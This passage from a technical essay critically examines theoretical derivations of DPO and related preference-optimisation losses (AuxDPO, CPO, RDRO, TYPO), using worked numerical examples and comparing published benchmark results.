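It is lowest when $\gamma$ is half the sum in the numerator. Substituting this value leaves, up to a constant,

$$\log\big(u_\theta^{\beta}+u_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}\big)=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{u_\theta}{u_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)+\beta\log u_{\text{ref}}.$$

The first term on the right is the DPO loss, and the second has no trainable parameters. In the running example with $\beta=1$, $u_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.5 and solution A has $u_\theta=0.05$, so the DPO loss for a recorded win is $\log 1.1$, or 0.095.

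Nobody could believe these assumptions. Both numbers are always positive, whereas draws from a Gaussian centred on zero would sometimes be negative, and one of the numbers is an output of the language model being trained rather than an observation. The power $\beta/2$ is chosen to produce DPO. Hu, He and Wipf introduce the transformed ratio as a probability, but it exceeds 1 whenever the rejected answer is the more likely one. They call their probabilistic model naive and say that they do not believe preferences are Gaussian. They argue that a loss should be judged by how it behaves in use, since even a false model can lead to it.

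The third route is the most serious. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, combine two older theories. The first concerns proper losses, which reward a forecaster for reporting their true probabilities. The second is stochastic choice theory, which asks when a person's choices behave as if each option had a hidden value. The derivation has three steps:

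1. Replace the KL penalty in the reward objective with a general divergence, and require that a trained policy be the best starting point for the next round of training, whatever the next rewards are. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the divergence must belong to the Bregman family, which includes the KL divergence and squared distance.

2. State axioms about choices. The main one says that if labellers prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, then they prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. Together with conditions on when labellers may abstain, the axioms imply that the chance of choosing one answer over another is an increasing function of the difference between their hidden values.

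3. Choose a proper loss for predicting the choices, and match the function in step 2 to it.

The KL divergence, the logistic function and the logarithmic loss then give DPO.

The requirement in step 1 isn't enough to prove the conclusion. The chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y(\pi(y)-\pi'(y))^2/\pi'(y)$, meets it, since it is lowest when the starting policy $\pi'$ equals the trained policy $\pi$, but it isn't a Bregman divergence. The theorem also assumes that the loss is an average of scores, one for each possible answer, which is the form that the statistician Savage proposed.

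Unlike the other two, this derivation explains why DPO needs little computation. Zhou and colleagues prove that, within their framework, the KL divergence is the only choice for which an answer's reward depends on that answer's probability alone. With any other choice, computing one reward could require the probabilities of many answers. However, the axioms allow many functions besides the logistic one, so DPO is only one of the losses they permit.

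The agreement between these derivations is weak evidence that any of their assumptions describes real labellers, because the assumptions were chosen, at least in part, to lead to DPO. This differs from having several proofs of one theorem, which normally add to our confidence in it because each starts from premises we already accept.

### When the policy is restricted

The original derivation gives a stronger guarantee than the others. It yields the same policy as RLHF with the true reward, but only if the policy is unrestricted. Hu, He and Wipf prove that the two policies can differ when the same restriction applies to both methods.

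The proof uses prompts with two answers, each with reference probability one half, and $\beta=1$. Let $\pi^*$ be the unrestricted RLHF optimum. In this case RLHF minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, while DPO minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Both divergences are zero at $\pi^*$, but if the network cannot reach $\pi^*$, they may rank the policies it can reach differently.

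Suppose a network cannot distinguish two prompts, so it must give the first answer the same probability under both. Labellers choose the first answer 99 per cent of the time for one prompt and 50 per cent for the other. DPO averages the two probabilities to get 0.745, the value that best predicts the labels. RLHF averages the log-odds to get 0.909, which gives the best balance of reward and KL penalty.

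Hu, He and Wipf also trained small policies over three answers, adding the same weight-decay penalty to both losses. DPO and RLHF gave almost identical policies without the penalty, but the policies grew considerably further apart as it increased. This confirms that the equivalence is fragile, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction. The two losses have different scales, so the same penalty restricts one more than the other. Even doubling a single loss while keeping the penalty fixed would change the resulting policy.

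Developers can't avoid the problem by removing the restrictions, because the DPO loss has no minimum on noise-free labels. Without restrictions such as early stopping, the reference model would therefore not influence the trained policy, but these restrictions also break the equivalence with RLHF.

### A projection that depends on the comparisons

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out what DPO estimates when the policy is restricted. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. A network with $d$ parameters can express only a $d$-dimensional family of implicit rewards, while the true reward has a separate value for each pair of prompt and answer.

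Their first result is that DPO picks the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often that pair was compared. The weights can affect which reward DPO picks only if the true reward is not expressible.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one parameter and three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so raising B's probability always lowers A's. Training starts from $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. The table gives the exact minimum for $\beta=10$ and unlimited, correctly generated preference data.

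| Pairs compared | A (best) | B | C (worst) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Almost only B with C | 0.301 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.968 |
| All pairs equally often | 0.348 | 0.319 | 0.333 | 1.014 |
| Almost only A with B | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.333 | 1.017 |

When nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO correctly learns that B is better than C. This policy can represent that preference only by making A, the best answer, less likely, which reduces the average reward below its starting value. RLHF with the true reward would choose roughly the same policy as the last row, however the comparisons were distributed. More data or a better optimiser would not help DPO here, since the table already assumes perfect data and perfect optimisation.

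The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implicit reward. Gopalan and colleagues show that when $\beta$ is large, some changes to the reward do not affect the RLHF policy. These are the changes whose product with the gradient of the answer's log-probability averages zero under the reference model. In the example, such an offset must be equal for A and B and can take any value for C. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 then split into implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, plus offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The offsets account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and $\theta$ ends at RLHF's value.

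This works only if the comparisons connect all three answers. If labellers compared only B with C, the offsets could explain the labels for any value of $\theta$.

AuxDPO also has a second, practical difficulty. Large networks have far more parameters than there are recorded answers, so the gradients of those answers are usually linearly independent. Only zero offsets then satisfy the condition exactly on the dataset, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore penalise violations batch by batch, add a second weighted term on the size of the offsets, and keep the offsets from vanishing, for instance with a small floor. So although AuxDPO is derived from the geometry of RLHF, its implementation includes several terms set by hand.

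It still performed well. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions, on subjects from law to chemistry, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The model scored 25.37% before preference training.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |
| MMLU-Pro training questions | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |

In a further test with two smaller models, Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of the network they trained. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it. The theory predicts an advantage in this setting, because a policy with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards. This result is therefore better evidence for the derivation than a benchmark score alone.

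### A falling loss and the wrong favourite

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, who are not the team behind DPO-Shift, locate a failure in the reference model. With $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_\theta$ again the log-probability margins of the preferred over the rejected answer under the reference model and the policy, their theorem states that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if every pair satisfies

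$$\Delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

In words, the policy that is optimal for RLHF must itself find the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

Suppose a reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected answer 0.20, labellers choose the preferred answer ten times out of eleven, and $\beta=1$. The condition fails because $\log(1/20)$ is −3.0, which is less than the right-hand side, −2.3. Multiplying the reference odds of 1 to 20 by the labellers' odds of 10 to 1 gives 1 to 2, so RLHF's best policy still makes the rejected answer twice as likely as the preferred one.

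An unrestricted policy trained with DPO on many such labels reaches the same odds of 1 to 2. The methods agree even though the condition fails, so the "only if" part of the theorem does not hold for exact optima. DPO's derivation substitutes an expression for the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry model, and this substitution is valid whichever answer the optimal policy favours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also prefers the rejected answer here and describe that as its optimal trade-off, so the objection applies to the objective that both methods share.

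Their warning about the loss is correct, however. In the example, the loss on a recorded win falls from 0.69 to 0.10 while the rejected answer remains more probable than the preferred one, which anyone monitoring only the loss would miss. With a single noise-free label, the loss would keep falling and the preferred answer would eventually become more probable, but training may stop before then. Yuan and colleagues showed that reference models often start out with the rejected answer more probable.

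To correct the problem, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective, $\gamma$ times the average of $\Delta_\theta$ over the pairs. They call the result constrained preference optimisation (CPO) and derive the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right).$$

The new objective has no maximum, because $\Delta_\theta$ grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, while the reward and the KL penalty stay finite. The derivation therefore describes an optimal policy that doesn't exist, and then replaces that policy's probabilities with the reference model's so that the loss can be computed.

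The margin is also hard to use as printed. In the printer example, the rejected answer had a log-probability of −43.4, so the sum in brackets is about $7\times10^{18}$. An answer with a log-probability of −100 would raise it to more than $10^{43}$. No single $\gamma$ gives sensible margins for both unless the probabilities are first rescaled, for instance by length.

A second version, E-CPOC, requires $\Delta_\theta$ to be at least $\gamma$ for every pair. Its margin depends on the unknown reward gap, which Yang and colleagues set to zero as a cautious choice. Without the smoothing that they apply, the loss is

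$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\max\{\gamma,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big).$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is the HyPO loss, which Yuan and colleagues proposed as a direct, practical fix for premature satisfaction. A long theoretical argument also leads to the same formula. It is better read as a constraint than as a prior, because a constraint on the finished policy may explicitly depend on which answer was preferred.

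Yang and colleagues tested CPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.47 | 19.2 |
| DPO | 25.09 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 25.91 | 30.0 |
| CPO | 26.57 | 32.6 |

CPO beats DPO on Arena-Hard by more than the reported 90 per cent intervals would explain, but CPO's interval overlaps with SimPO's. These gains support adding a margin, but they provide little evidence about the objective it came from.

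### What a stated model can offer

When a loss is derived from an explicit probabilistic model, readers can inspect the model's assumptions and use them to predict where the method will fail. The derivation may also guarantee that the policy approaches a definite target as data accumulate. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) claims all three benefits for relative density ratio optimisation (RDRO), so RDRO is a good test of the case for derivations.

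RDRO learns from single answers marked good or bad. Let $p^+$ be the distribution of good answers to a prompt and $p^-$ that of bad ones. The target is $p^+$, and the central assumption is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=\alpha\,p^+(y)+(1-\alpha)\,p^-(y).$$

This is PIPA-M's assumption with the same class prior, $\alpha$, for every prompt.

An earlier method by Higuchi and Suzuki, direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), starts from the same equation and estimates $p^-/p^+$. That ratio becomes infinite for an answer that is never good, and the gradients exploded in training. Higuchi and Suzuki stabilised the loss with an extra transformation, but their proof of convergence doesn't cover the transformed loss.

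Takahashi and colleagues estimate $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead. By the mixture equation, this ratio can never exceed $1/\alpha$. They train a classifier to distinguish good answers from reference answers, with the log-ratio $T=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its score. The mixture equation then replaces the average over reference answers with averages over the labelled ones. Writing $\varphi(T)=\log(1+e^T)$, the loss is

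$$(1+\alpha)\varphi(T)-T\ \text{ for a good answer},\qquad (1-\alpha)\varphi(T)\ \text{ for a bad one}.$$

The loss stops raising a good answer's probability once it has grown by a factor of $1/\alpha$. The function that DDRO needed as a patch follows here from the derivation, and the method needs no separate KL penalty. The derivation was useful because it identified the cause of a failure and led to a remedy.

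The convergence theorem is a weak guarantee for whole answers, because their probabilities are tiny. It bounds the average squared difference between the policy's probabilities and those of $p^+$, and the bound shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that the network can represent $p^+$. If the right probability is $e^{-14.3}$, as for the preferred printer answer under the starting model, a policy that never gives this answer has a squared error of only $4\times10^{-13}$. The bound also contains a constant that, for the logistic loss, becomes infinite when the policy can push an answer's ratio to zero. Since training lowers this ratio for bad answers, the theorem needs a lower limit on it.

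The most questionable assumption is that $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose a tenth of the reference model's answers to a hard prompt are good, and we treat the good ones as a single answer and the bad ones as another. The target always gives the good answer. RDRO reaches this target with $\alpha=0.1$, but with $\alpha=0.5$ the policy that minimises the loss gives the good answer only 26 per cent of the time. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest estimating a separate $\alpha$ for each prompt, which is close to PIPA's learned class prior.

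Their choice of $\alpha$ also doesn't match the equation, where $\alpha$ is the share of good answers among the reference model's own answers. They set it to the share of good answers in each dataset, 0.39 for one and 0.5 for the other. The second dataset comes from splitting preference pairs, so half of its answers are good by construction, whatever the reference model would have written.

Takahashi and colleagues also stress that RDRO does not use the Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose three labellers rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of rewards fits these preferences, and the best Bradley-Terry estimate gives all three answers the same reward. The same argument applies to every choice function in Zhou and colleagues' framework.

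But RDRO doesn't represent the cycle either. If all pairs are compared equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so splitting the pairs into good and bad answers gives both sets the same distribution. With a uniform reference model, RDRO and DPO both leave the policy unchanged. RDRO converges to its target without assuming a model of how labellers compare answers, but the target no longer includes information about which answer beat which.

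The experiments used three random seeds and AlpacaEval with a correction for length. The two datasets were a version of UltraFeedback with single labels and the dataset made by splitting pairs. DPO used the original pairs.

| Data | Method | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-3B | Llama-3B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | KTO | 5.22 | 7.92 | 9.94 | 9.34 |
| Single labels | DDRO | 5.36 | 7.89 | 12.07 | 15.66 |
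| Single labels | RDRO | 5.60 | 8.93 | 12.63 | 17.31 |
| Split pairs | KTO | 5.32 | 8.24 | 12.76 | 13.92 |
| Split pairs | DDRO | 5.17 | 8.46 | 12.49 | 17.27 |
| Split pairs | RDRO | 5.30 | 8.79 | 12.72 | 17.10 |
| Original pairs | DPO | 7.13 | 12.42 | 10.06 | 16.04 |

RDRO had the highest average for every model on the first dataset, with significant gains on both Llama models. On the second, it was about level with DDRO, but DPO did much better on both Qwen models despite its stricter assumption about labellers. However, DPO also gets more information from the pairs.

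RDRO beat DDRO on the first dataset at every value of $\alpha$ tried, which makes the method easy to use. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the bounded loss, since a wrong value of $\alpha$ should affect the results more if $\alpha$ really worked as a class prior.

### A prior found afterwards

Hu, He and Wipf took the opposite approach and designed a loss by listing the behaviour they wanted. It should leave the policy alone where the reference model already matches the labellers, and it should not depend on a derivation that restrictions can break. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and labellers also prefer the first 80 per cent of the time, DPO with $\beta=1$ moves the first to 0.94. Their loss, TYPO, keeps it at 0.8:

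$$\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\right)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

Although they avoided a derivation through RLHF, this loss has a simple Bayesian one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry likelihood with $\log\pi_\theta$ as the reward. The second is the negative logarithm, up to a constant, of

$$p(\pi)\propto\prod_y\pi(y)^{\lambda\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

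This is a Dirichlet distribution over policies. It can be normalised, it peaks at the reference model, and it has the same effect as $\lambda$ imaginary good answers drawn from that model. With one pair per prompt and a freely adjustable policy, minimising TYPO gives a MAP estimate. Hu, He and Wipf set $\lambda$ to 0.05 in their test on Anthropic's dialogue data, which is equivalent to a twentieth of an imaginary answer per prompt. But they had first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers, so the prior there already depended on the labels.

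The derivation gives $\lambda$ a meaning and predicts that the total of the two probabilities stays at its reference value, which is not obvious from the formula. The likelihood depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, so only the prior can determine their total. In the running example the total stays at 0.03 for any positive $\lambda$. This is the identity constraint of the C2-DPO family, which Asadi and colleagues imposed by hand. At $\lambda=0.05$ and after one recorded win, the preferred answer gets almost all of the 0.03 and the rejected one about 0.000015. The prior barely limits the ratio at this $\lambda$, so a developer who finds one comparison too weak to support odds of 2,000 to 1 knows to increase $\lambda$.

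A derivation of this kind can show what a loss assumes, what its settings mean and which policy it would reach under ideal conditions, but not whether that policy is desirable. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, the identity constraint, which follows from a proper prior, did worse than the logarithmic constraint, for which nobody has found a comparable justification.
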